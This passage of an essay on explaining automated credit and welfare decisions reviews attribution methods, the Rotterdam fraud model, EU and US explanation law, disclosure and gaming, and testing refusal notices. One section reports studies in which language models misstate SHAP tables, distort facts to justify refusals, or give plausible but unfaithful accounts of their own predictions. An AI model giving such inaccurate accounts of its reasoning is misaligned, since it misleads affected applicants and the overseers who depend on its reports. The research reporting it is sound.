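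Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, they can construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs for people unlike her. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same share, and a rule for reading shares must treat them alike. If the rule has an 80% chance of being right about every model in which more income helps, it has at most a 20% chance of being right about some models in which more income hurts, which is no better than answering "helps" at random 80% of the time.

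The theorem applies only when the feature takes more than a few values, the baseline includes cases some distance from the applicant, and the type of model is flexible enough for a feature's effect to vary, as neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, because a feature has the same effect everywhere in them. The theorem also does not imply that the shares are misleading for every real model, since training might rarely produce models for which they are.

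To find out, the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature affected the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

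This finding and that of the freight study, in which removing the top features changed many predictions, may both hold because the studies tested changes of different sizes. Removing a feature is a large change, similar to the comparison with a baseline that SHAP uses, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range. Attributions can be good at identifying the features that set a case apart and still be poor at predicting the effect of a modest change, which is what applicants usually want to know.

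Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on enough altered cases to answer it. Their formula gives the number of cases needed. Suppose the developers want to know whether a change of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. Five random trials then detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. For ten features that may have an effect only in combination, the number rises to about 20,000. A lender with access to its own model can easily run five trials per feature, and the loan applicant's case took only four runs.

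*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that shares for single features fail even on some very simple functions, but that shares for groups of features can succeed. For the loan applicant, a grouped account could list 0.30 for debt alone, 0.10 for the short job history alone, and a further 0.20 for having both. These figures still add up to 0.60, but they now show the interaction.

### Explanations worded by a language model

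A table of shares is hard to read, so developers increasingly have a language model turn it into a paragraph. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, uses the language model only for this and not to give its own account of the decision. The language model's wording can still introduce new errors.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared such paragraphs with the SHAP values behind them. All the language models stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but they made more mistakes about the direction and importance of each feature's effect, especially the cheaper models. The German Credit data contain facts that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk, such as having no checking account or a "critical" credit history. Three such facts caused 43% of the errors of direction on that data set. The language models had followed common expectations about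 credit instead of the table, and in other cases they distorted the facts to justify the refusal. Because these facts are more common in some groups of applicants, the errors are too.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a system for explaining credit risk, built as the research literature recommends, failed a minimal check of this kind. Readers prefer explanations written as paragraphs to tables, so errors in the paragraphs can do more harm.

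Developers can catch many of these errors automatically. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank, direction and value of every feature from each paragraph, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends corrections back to the language model. If the loan applicant's letter named her short job history as the main reason, this check would flag it. But the check can't correct for anything the table gets wrong or leaves out, so a letter that passes would still not reveal the interaction.

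A language model that makes a prediction itself can also write an explanation of it. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats these explanations as unverified claims. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives examples on financial data in which small language models described a feature as raising the score, although higher values of it went with strongly lower SHAP values. SHAP can also get the direction of an effect wrong, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't show which account is false. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) avoids this problem by directly testing how much the concepts in a question affect a language model's answer. It compares the most influential concepts with those the model's explanation mentions, and finds explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

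### Using explanations to find errors

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept much of this criticism and still use the methods to look for faults in a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, for example, treats explanations as signals to use alongside other tests. A misleading explanation does less harm to a developer, who wastes an afternoon following it, than to an applicant, who may spend her savings acting on it.

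Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the original posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). People with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better version from its explanations. Other non-experts improved the original classifier by marking words to delete, which took each of them about four minutes per round.

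In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, then the same predictions with the decisive parts of each picture highlighted:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

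The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and the planted fault was easy to see once the explanations highlighted it. The result still supports the narrower use. Developers can confirm such a suspicion without LIME by testing the classifier on huskies in snow.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on tasks that included detecting features that should not matter. A lender can therefore use an attribution to discover that its model relies on applicants' postcodes, but should not use one to assure a regulator that the model ignores them. To support that claim, the lender has to change the postcodes and see whether the outputs change, and check whether other features act as proxies for them.

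### A large field without an agreed method

Researchers have produced many explanation methods without settling which ones are valid. For *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (2025), Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat surveyed more than 16,000 publications on explainable AI for the French data protection authority. No technique appears to have won general acceptance, and the field has no agreed definitions or measures of success. Proportionally, it produces at least five times as many literature reviews as comparable topics in computer science, and the reviews classify the methods in competing ways. Results like those of Bilodeau and colleagues seem to have had little effect on practice. In their overview of the series, *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (2025), Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat add that no method has provoked a real controversy.

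To defend an explanation, a deployer therefore has to show how it performed in checks on the deployer's own model and data, not just name the popular method that produced it.

Berkouk and colleagues propose a reason for the lack of consensus. The vocabulary of "explainable AI" spread from 2016, soon after the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme on the subject. Users, regulators and critics then added their own demands. Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited authors in explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they joined the field, and only ten of the 100 most cited authors in AI appear in the survey. From this, the researchers suggest that the field absorbs outside criticism, which lets those who build the models carry on undisturbed. They do not accuse anyone of intending this, and they present it as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

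The figures fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. Developers, regulators and affected people need different answers, so a field that served all of them honestly would also produce many methods and reviews. A better test would be to follow cases in which a deployer added explanations after complaints about a system, and see whether the complaints stopped even when the explanations failed basic checks.

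## Explaining the decision and its social setting to the person affected

Suppose the lender's letter correctly tells the loan applicant that the model put her risk of default at 0.80, that the limit is 0.45, and that without her debt the risk would have been 0.30. She may still want to know what the lender counts as a default, whether its records include people with working lives like hers, whether anybody looked at her application, and who could reverse the refusal. She can't find these answers in the model because they depend on what target people chose, what data they collected, what they decided staff would do with the score, and whether they gave anyone the power to change the result.

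### When a rule outside the model decides

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides before an exam that the class will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. She got it partly because of the quality of her paper, which was the best in the class, and partly because the teacher would give only one A. Under a different rule, several students with equally thoughtful papers could have had an A.

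Lenders can also judge applicants relative to one another. If a lender has money for 500 loans a month and gives them to the 500 applicants with the lowest predicted risk, the cutoff is the 500th applicant's risk. Someone with a risk of 0.50 might then get a loan in a quiet month but be refused in a busy one. Her feature attribution would be identical in both months, so it could not explain the difference. Any advice about clearing a debt would also depend on who else applied.

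A socio-structural explanation accounts for a model's output by describing the social conditions that shaped the model's data and use. Smart and Kasirzadeh take their idea of social structure from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She used the term for the institutional rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that open some options to people and close others. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that in some socially important uses, the main constraints on a model's behaviour lie outside the model.

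### Why low costs looked like good health

Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that US hospitals commonly used to allocate scarce health-care resources. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with equal need. The algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Smart and Kasirzadeh report from that study that care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

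An invented example shows what such a gap does. A hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000 a year. Each chronic condition adds $2,000, and Black patients cost $1,800 less at every level of illness:

| Chronic conditions | Cost, white patients | Cost, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $10,200 |

A Black patient needs six conditions to qualify, while a white patient needs five. This can happen even if the model predicts costs perfectly and does not use race as a feature, because bills are already lower for Black patients with the same number of conditions.

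A feature attribution for a Black patient with five conditions would assign much of the result to her low past costs. That is faithful to the model, and it could yield the correct counterfactual that she would have qualified if her care had cost $1,800 more, but nobody can sensibly act on this. If the hospital also explains that the model predicts costs, a doctor can object that cost is the wrong target. The socio-structural explanation adds the reason her costs are low. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute Black patients' lower costs to a history of exclusion, lack of access to care, and too little investment in health care for Black communities.

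The last step helps the hospital choose a better target. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills, so a developer who knows only that "cost was biased" could replace cost with the number of diagnosed conditions, which has a milder form of the same fault.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. Without that comparison, the explanation about access to care would have been only a plausible guess. Smart and Kasirzadeh do not work out how much of the $1,800 comes from each cause they name. A hospital would need to know this before deciding whether to change its model, opening hours or referral practice.

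Smart and Kasirzadeh give a more detailed example, an invented hiring case. A model subtracts 0.1 from a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. Among the candidates, 40% of women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of men have gaps, averaging one year. The average penalty is therefore 0.10 for women (0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1) and 0.01 for men. An attribution would correctly show each woman how much her gap lowered her score, but not that women take on most of the childcare and that the model counts this as a lack of qualification. One remedy they suggest is a human review of anyone who loses more than 0.2 for a gap, which would include a woman with the average gap of 2.5 years.

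Such explanations describe patterns across many people and can be wrong about any one of them. A particular Black patient may have had low costs because she was healthy that year. A notice to an individual is safer if it states the weakness of the measure and invites a correction: "We estimate your need for care from what your care has cost. If you went without treatment you needed, our estimate may be too low, so please tell us." Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that these explanations are not useful everywhere and require sociological knowledge that many developers lack.

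### What staff did with earlier scores

A member of staff often uses the score to make the decision. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, describe a seller at a cloud software company who asks an AI tool what price to offer a large financial client. She studies the tool's technical explanations, finds them sound, and submits the recommended price, but the client chooses a competitor. She lacks information about how her colleagues handled earlier recommendations and about circumstances the model did not cover, such as limits on the client's budget or a pandemic.

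Ehsan and colleagues propose to add this knowledge under the name of social transparency. Alongside a recommendation, the system shows what earlier users did with its outputs, who they were, when they acted and why. In the lender's case, a loan officer who is looking at a predicted risk of 0.52 might see this entry:

| | Entry in the lender's record |
|---|---|
| What | Approved a loan at a predicted risk of 0.52 |
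| Who | A senior loan officer |
| When | 12 May, in the week the credit register changed its software |
| Why | The applicant had repaid her debt, and the register still showed it |

The officer learns something about the register that no attribution contains, and she can check whether her own applicant has the same problem. Ehsan and colleagues explored the idea by interviewing 29 people who use or build AI systems about a fictional design. They concluded that it could make the context of the technology, the decision and the organisation visible. Such interviews can show what practitioners would like, but not whether it would improve their decisions. Officers may also copy each other's mistakes, for example if earlier exceptions mostly went to applicants who resembled the staff.

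The design serves the people who operate a system. An affected person has no right to read about other applicants, but she can use the totals. If loan officers reviewed 1,000 refusals last year and reversed three, the sentence "a loan officer reviews every refusal" is true but gives her a false impression of her chances of a reversal. The low number might mean that the model is nearly always right, or that the officers approve whatever it produces. The lender can find out which with a blind check like the one suggested for the contractor documents.

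### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology examined a whole decision process in this way. They studied a model that the city of Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for fraud. The benefit, *bijstand*, supports people who can work but have no job and no longer receive unemployment insurance. If the city had chosen at random, a recipient could have expected to be re-examined about once every six years.

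Rotterdam's model added up the outputs of many decision trees and used 315 features. In 2019, the city started 22% of its fraud investigations because of it. Journalists later obtained the code and training data and found that the model performed poorly and picked out people from vulnerable groups much more often than expected. Specialists had chosen many of the cases in the training data, so some groups were probably overrepresented. The city stopped using the model in 2021.

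Several groups shared control of the process. Consultants interviewed recipients and entered the data, a second team selected people for re-examination, and a third carried out the re-examinations. A research team from another part of the city administration maintained the model. The alderman responsible for welfare coordinated how many people the model would nominate, so a recipient's chance of being investigated depended partly on that number, much as Mary's A depended on the teacher's curve. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had reported in 2021 that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole system.

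Buszydlik and colleagues used a method from safety engineering. They mapped who was supposed to control what, looked for ways each control could fail, and considered whether the best imaginable explanation method would prevent each failure.

| What could go wrong | Would an explanation method help? |
|---|---|
| The data contain subjective or irrelevant features | Hardly, because people have to judge which features are legitimate |
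| Staff cannot tell when to overrule a score | Partly |
| Recipients do not learn that a model selected them | No, the city has to tell them |
| Recipients complain late or never, since they depend on the benefit and can't argue with a score | Partly, by showing what they could change |
| The model selects the same person again after an investigation has cleared her | No, staff need a rule against it |

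Even the partial remedies were weak. One standard program for finding counterfactuals proposed changes to as many as 70 features at once, which no recipient could use. Advice such as "attend your appointments" would have been more practical, since missed appointments were among the five most important features. Staff checking the model's 315 features for bias against combinations of two would have had to examine 49,455 pairs, and describing a group such as "single mothers" takes about five features.

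The failure to inform recipients matters most here because it comes before all the others. Someone who does not know that a model selected her cannot ask how it works or argue that it was wrong about her. Buszydlik and colleagues could not establish whether even the officers who carried out the re-examinations knew how the city had chosen whom to re-examine.

Their conclusion that explanation methods could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards rests on public documents and reasoning. They did not observe the system or interview recipients, and dividing the hazards differently would change the count. They also argue that an interpretable model would not have removed the hazards, because even a simple formula is unreadable with 315 features. Rudin would presumably reply that nobody should call such a formula interpretable, and that a list of four rules would have made the model's part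 much easier to question. But the city could still have applied four clear rules in secret and investigated the same person every two years.

### Explaining without opening the model

Rotterdam's recipients needed an answer they could act on more than the model's parameters. Esposito (2023) generalizes this point in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* She builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people form their own understanding from what others say rather than receiving thoughts directly from another mind. When a loan officer explains a refusal, she gives the applicant additional information rather than revealing what happened in her brain. The explanation succeeds if the applicant understands enough to respond, object or ask for more.

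On this view, a model can stay opaque while a separate procedure produces answers for the people who question it, and different people can get different answers. The trade-off between performance and explanation then matters much less, because the explanation comes after the result and does not constrain the model. Esposito adds that critics apply a double standard by wanting algorithms to reveal the process behind a result while accepting descriptions and rationalisations from people.

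Esposito is right that an explanation need not resemble the computation. The table of four runs that shows how debt and job history affect the applicant's risk contains none of the model's parameters, but it is the best explanation of her result so far. Esposito's test of success is too generous, however, because a false explanation can pass it. The story of the bacteria that eat glucose was false, yet it allowed medical students to respond and ask further questions. An explanation for an applicant also has to be right about how the model would respond to a change. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation shows only that users can make sense of what they receive, and she leaves open the separate question of whether they then use the result well and whether society benefits.

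### The comparison with human deciders

The double standard has a basis in psychology. Rannisto and Turunen, in *We are all black boxes*, quote the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who conclude from decades of research that people have little or no direct access to their own mental processes. The reasons people give in good faith are often rationalisations after the fact. Some infer that machines would be an improvement. Rannisto and Turunen cite Frida Polli, a neuroscientist and company head, who claims that we can identify and correct bias in AI but cannot correct it in humans.

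Officials have used the same argument to defend new systems. Carrigan (2019), in *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent*, quotes a researcher who visited public services in Indiana, Los Angeles and Allegheny County. Administrators and developers there told her that nobody can know what a caseworker is thinking without using data to find patterns in their decisions. She found this deeply troubling because it gives up on empathy and on the possibility that people develop ethically.

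Rannisto and Turunen accept the psychology but reject the conclusion. They regard transparency as something that happens between people. An official who is hard to read can still be answerable if others can hold her responsible, she then has to justify what she did, and they can debate her justification. A group can discover that a reason is bad even if the person who gave it believed it.

Including a phone number in a decision letter is not enough to make the decision answerable. When the Finnish bank Osuuspankki refused Turunen a car loan by automated decision, it told him to call customer service for an explanation. The representative could only read out that "the machine makes an overall assessment using data". Turunen reached a human being but got no justification, because the bank had given its employee neither the knowledge nor, apparently, the authority to provide one.

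Institutions have also long built checks around human judgement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions about contesting algorithmic decisions, mentions written criteria, training about unconscious bias, and panels that decide important cases together. These measures do not prove that human decisions are fair, but they show that a loan officer with rules and an appeals panel should be compared with a model that has equivalent checks, rather than a brain with a neural network.

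The lender can rerun its model on the same application with a different postcode, but it can't do this with an officer who remembers the file. The officer can consider facts for which the model has no feature, such as a signed contract for a new job. A refused applicant benefits from both advantages if the lender tests the model on her case and then lets someone with authority hear what the model could not take into account.

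### What the law requires

European data protection law combines the two to some extent. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 adds the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Buszydlik and colleagues note that the regulation also requires deployers to provide information even when nobody requests it, which is directly relevant to Rotterdam's silence.

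The EU Court of Justice clarified the duty in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation.

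These rights cover only decisions that a system makes on its own, so a deployer may try to avoid them by claiming that a member of staff made the final choice. The court made this harder in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that the score itself is the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The lender whose officers reverse three refusals in 1,000 would have difficulty arguing that its scores are only advice.

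Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, including where a person decides with the system's help. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits now begin on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so its date probably did not change. But the proposal did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and a deployer could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

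In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit is much older than trained models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can request them. Citing internal standards or a score that was too low is not specific enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it relied on, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Neither law makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

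A notice can satisfy the American rules and still give the applicant little help. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be useful, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Existing debt" and "length of employment" would be acceptable reasons. The three models that gave the applicant identical Shapley shares would also produce identical reasons, although they differ in what she could change to get the loan. The European court's suggestion would help her more because it would show this difference.

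### Testing a claim that secrecy is necessary

Deployers commonly justify withholding such details by saying that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a way to judge these claims. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has interests of her own, and the principal cannot easily observe what she does. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the deployer as its agent, at least where the law gives the deployer public duties, such as a duty not to discriminate. Disclosure exposes the deployer to harms such as lawsuits and embarrassment, while most of the benefits go to others. The deployer will therefore tend to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure, even if it has no bad intentions.

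Disclosure can cause serious gaming only under four conditions. The proxy has to be loose enough to leave room for it. The information has to concern something people can change, the change has to be worth its cost to them, and it has to improve their score without making them more eligible in fact. Most of what a lender might disclose fails at least one of these:

| The lender discloses that it counts | Can an applicant change it? | Would that be gaming? |
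|---|---|---|
| A missed payment three years ago | No | No |
| Existing debt | Yes, by paying it off | No, because she can then better afford a new loan |
| A phone battery below 20% | Yes, by charging it | Yes, because a full battery does not help her repay |

The battery feature carries a real risk of gaming, and it is also the feature the lender would find hardest to defend. Cofone and Strandburg point out that the best protection against gaming is a proxy more closely connected to what the deployer wants to know. They also distinguish gaming from correcting errors. If a program wrongly marks women down, an applicant who removes a hint of her sex from her CV makes the decision more accurate.

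Trade secrecy has a narrower justification than companies often suggest. It is meant to let an innovator earn back an investment before others copy the result. That justification does not apply to a public office that built its own system, and it hardly applies to one that paid a supplier to develop it, since the price already covered the work. It can apply to a product that a company sells to many customers. Even then, secrecy can last longer than the investment justifies, because outsiders can rarely reconstruct a decision system that its owner runs in private, whereas they can take apart a machine they have bought.

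To decide how much more a deployer should reveal, Cofone and Strandburg begin with its error profile, the rates of undeserved benefits and undeserved refusals in the population and in each important group. Publishing these figures gives applicants nothing to manipulate and competitors nothing to copy, so the deployer should always do it. What happens next depends on the figures:

- If both error rates are low in every group, the system is probably well designed and also hard to game, and any remaining need for secrecy deserves a hearing.
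- If both are high, neither excuse is convincing. People can't usefully game a system that is wrong so often, and there is little innovation to protect.
- If they lie in between, the deployer has to justify any imbalance between the two kinds of error or between groups, and without a good justification it has to disclose more.

An average error rate can hide the imbalance between groups. In one of their examples, a system with an overall error rate of 10% is correct for 97% of one group and 65% of another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the population. Inconsistency is another warning sign. If a deployer already grants many undeserved benefits but refuses disclosure because a few more people might obtain them, it probably has a different reason for refusing.

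The test is useful only if the measure of error is good. If the hospitals had published an error profile comparing predicted costs with actual costs, their algorithm could have looked equally accurate for Black and white patients. Cofone and Strandburg want deployers to measure errors against the decision society would consider right. Where nobody knows the right answer, they suggest reviewing a sample of cases more closely. A lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, but it could lend to a small random sample of them and publish the results.

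The lender can also disclose different information to different people. It can give the applicant the reasons for her refusal, publish the error profile, and show the full model to a regulator under a duty of confidence. The court in C-203/22 took a similar approach, requiring a company that invokes trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

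New York City's school admissions show how loosely institutions use trade secrecy and the fear of gaming to justify withholding information. The city assigns places using priority rules and a random number for each child. According to Cofone and Strandburg, officials gave both reasons for keeping the process from parents, though parents cannot influence a random number and the city does not compete with anyone for its pupils.

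### A notice to the refused applicant

The lender in the running example could answer the applicant's questions on two pages. This notice assumes that the model refused her without human involvement. The details beyond her risk figures are invented:

| Her question | Line in the notice |
|---|---|
| What did you decide, and who decided it? | We have refused your application of 3 March. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. |
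| What did the program try to predict? | It estimated the chance that you would stop repaying the loan within two years. It does not count payments that arrive late. |
| What was the result? | It estimated this chance at 80 in 100. We do not lend above 45 in 100. |
| Why was my result so high? | You have a debt of 8,000 euros and have been in your job for five months. Each raised the estimate, and the two together raised it further. |
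| Where did you get these facts? | The debt comes from the credit register, as of 1 March. The date you started your job comes from your application. If either is wrong, tell us and we will run the program again. |
| What would have led to a different decision? | Without the debt, and with everything else the same, the estimate would have been 30 in 100, and we would have lent to you. With a longer time in your job but the same debt, it would have been 50 in 100, and we would still have refused. |
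| Will that work if I apply again? | We cannot promise it. We review the program and the limit every year. If you use savings to pay the debt, ask us first, because savings also affect the estimate. |
| What did the program learn from? | It learned from loans we made between 2020 and 2023. Few of those borrowers had recently changed jobs, so its estimate for you is less certain. |
| Why is the limit 45 in 100? | Our credit committee set it. Above this limit, we expect to lose money on loans of this kind. |
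| What does the program not know about me? | It does not know why you changed jobs or whether your contract is permanent. If this matters, send us the contract. |
| Who can change the decision? | A loan officer can approve your loan despite the estimate. Last year, 400 applicants asked for a review, and our officers approved 60 of them. |
| How do I object? | Write to the review team at the address below by 30 April. You will get a written answer with reasons within 14 days. If you disagree with it, you can complain to the data protection authority. |

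The lender fills in these lines from different sources. Its developers get the figures on debt and job history by running the model on altered versions of her application, including one in which her savings pay off the debt. Someone has to compare her with the training data to write the line about past borrowers. The credit committee has to supply the reason for the limit, and the review team has to count its own decisions.

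Some applicants will read only the first lines, so the lender could put the decision, the two reasons and how to object on the first page, and the rest on the second. For an American applicant, it would add the name of the agency that supplied the credit report and her rights regarding it. A welfare office could answer most of the same questions in its notice. In Rotterdam, the city would have told recipients in the first line that a model had selected them and that this was not evidence of fraud. It would also have stated how often it could re-examine the same person.

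The lender should not send an untrue statement. If no loan officer has the authority to overrule the program, the lender has to give somebody that authority before it can offer a review.

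## Testing whether the people affected understand and can object

To find out whether applicants will understand the two-page notice, the lender's staff have to give it to people like those the lender refuses and see what those people can do with it. The staff can't judge this by rereading the notice themselves, because they already know what they meant.

### Four abilities to measure

Keenan and Sokol point out in *Mind the Gap!* (2023) that whether someone understands an automated decision is not a yes-or-no question. An affected person needs an explanation for particular purposes, however, and a tester can check each of them separately:

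| Ability | Task after reading the notice | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a changed case | "You clear the debt and also stay longer in your job. Is the estimate now above or below 30 in 100?" | Below (it is 20) |
| Spot an error in one's own record | "Compare the notice with this bank letter, which confirms that you repaid the debt in January." | The debt in the notice is out of date |
| Lodge a relevant objection | "Write what you would send to the review team." | Something that would change the result if it is true |
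| Trust the system as far as it deserves | "Here are 20 decisions with explanations. Which would you accept?" | The correct ones |

The prediction task should use a case that the notice does not mention. The lender's notice gives the estimate without the debt as 30 in 100, so a question about that figure only tests whether people read it. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) studied how to explain a security technology to non-experts. In three of four scenarios, participants who had read that the technology protects against malicious software were significantly more likely to answer a question about malicious programs correctly, because the explanation had given them the answer. The study recommends telling people directly what they need to know, which is good advice for writing a notice but makes the notice harder to test.

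The test should include at least one question that the notice doesn't answer, such as what would happen if the applicant repaid half her debt. The right response is "I can't tell", and a participant who confidently gives a figure understands less than she thinks.

For the error task, some participants should get a notice without errors. Suppose 70 of 100 people report the outdated debt, but 30 of another 100 report an error in a correct notice. Some people evidently object to whatever they receive, so the notice accounts for about 40 percentage points, not 70. The lender should use invented files, since it can't send false records to real applicants.

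The developers can often judge an objection by running the model again with the disputed fact corrected. Correcting the debt would get the applicant the loan, but correcting only the starting date of her job would not, so someone who disputes only the date has found a real error but would still be refused. The model cannot be used to assess an objection about a permanent contract. Two reviewers should judge objections of this kind independently, without knowing which version of the notice the person objecting had read.

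To measure trust, the tester has to include wrong decisions. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, notes that many include a group that gets no explanation, and that researchers can also vary whether the explanations are correct. In this invented result, 15 of the 20 decisions are correct:

| | Accept a correct decision | Accept a wrong decision | Accept overall |
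|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 30% | 68% |

Explanation A led people to accept more wrong decisions and, unlike explanation B, did not help them tell right decisions from wrong ones. A would still score higher than B on a survey that measured only how much people trust the system.

### Comparing two versions of a notice

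Suppose the lender assigns 200 people at random to read either its old letter or the new notice. The prediction question has three possible answers: above, below, or impossible to tell. Of the 100 people with the old letter, 45 answer correctly, compared with 60 of the 100 with the new notice. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95% interval is:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) = 0.15 ± 0.137

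The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. This is reasonable evidence that the new notice helps people answer this question. If it costs no more to send, the lender should use it.

The lender could not claim that the notice improves understanding by 15 points, because an improvement of 2 points or 25 would also fit the data. It would need about 750 people in each group to narrow the interval to 5 points on either side. It also could not claim that applicants understand the notice, since 40 of 100 answered wrong and some of the other 60 were probably guessing. If everyone who didn't know picked one of the three answers at random, about 40 people in the new-notice group and 18 in the old-letter group knew the answer.

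The result also might not hold for the people who most need help. If 20 people in each group read German as a second language and the same 15-point gap appeared among them, the interval would run from about −16 to 46 points. The lender should also name its main question beforehand rather than choose the best result afterwards. With ten unrelated questions and two equally good notices, there is about a 40% chance that at least one question shows a "significant" difference.

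Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't make them resemble refused applicants. Someone the lender pays to read about a fictional refusal has time, no worries about money and no reason to be angry. She may also answer every question correctly, yet never write an objection if she were refused herself.

### What affected people ask about

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people much closer to the decisions, recruited in person, mostly through an employment agency and at an apartment complex where many retirees live. Their list of participants includes 15 potentially affected people, mainly job-seekers and retirees, and nine professionals: six employment counsellors, two care workers and a doctor. All 24 had little or no experience with AI.

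Half the participants heard about an algorithm that would predict job-seekers' chances of employment. Austria's public employment agency had commissioned it but never put it into live use. The other half heard about a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Before voting on whether to adopt the system, each participant had 30 minutes to question the interviewer, who answered aloud. After 15 minutes, the interviewer gave them a list of questions that AI developers and designers had compiled.

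| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and background | 69 | Why does the agency want this system? |
| Use in practice | 89 | Who can correct a mistake? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the training data come from? |
| The system itself | 187 | Which features does it consider? |

The last row exaggerates the interest in technical matters, because participants asked many of those questions only after seeing the developers' list. The exception was questions about features, which participants mostly asked unprompted, and 28 of those 31 questions concerned the employment algorithm. People who saw high risks in a system wanted to know why an institution was introducing it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. These findings support including the lender's reasons and its review procedure in the notice alongside the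 model's figures. But participants were voting on a future system and had not received a decision about themselves, and 24 interviews cannot show how common each question is among applicants.

Some participants wanted to rely on another person's judgement. One asked the interviewer, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Others asked what their families or the agency's staff thought. Schmude and colleagues regard this as a normal way to divide mental work, though it makes people dependent on whomever they choose. Many applicants will take a lender's notice to a debt adviser, so the lender should test it on advisers too. Keenan and Sokol add that a single fixed explanation may not suit people with different knowledge and aims, and argue for explanations in the form of a dialogue. A tester can approximate this by letting participants ask questions and recording those the notice doesn't answer.

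### Feeling informed and being informed

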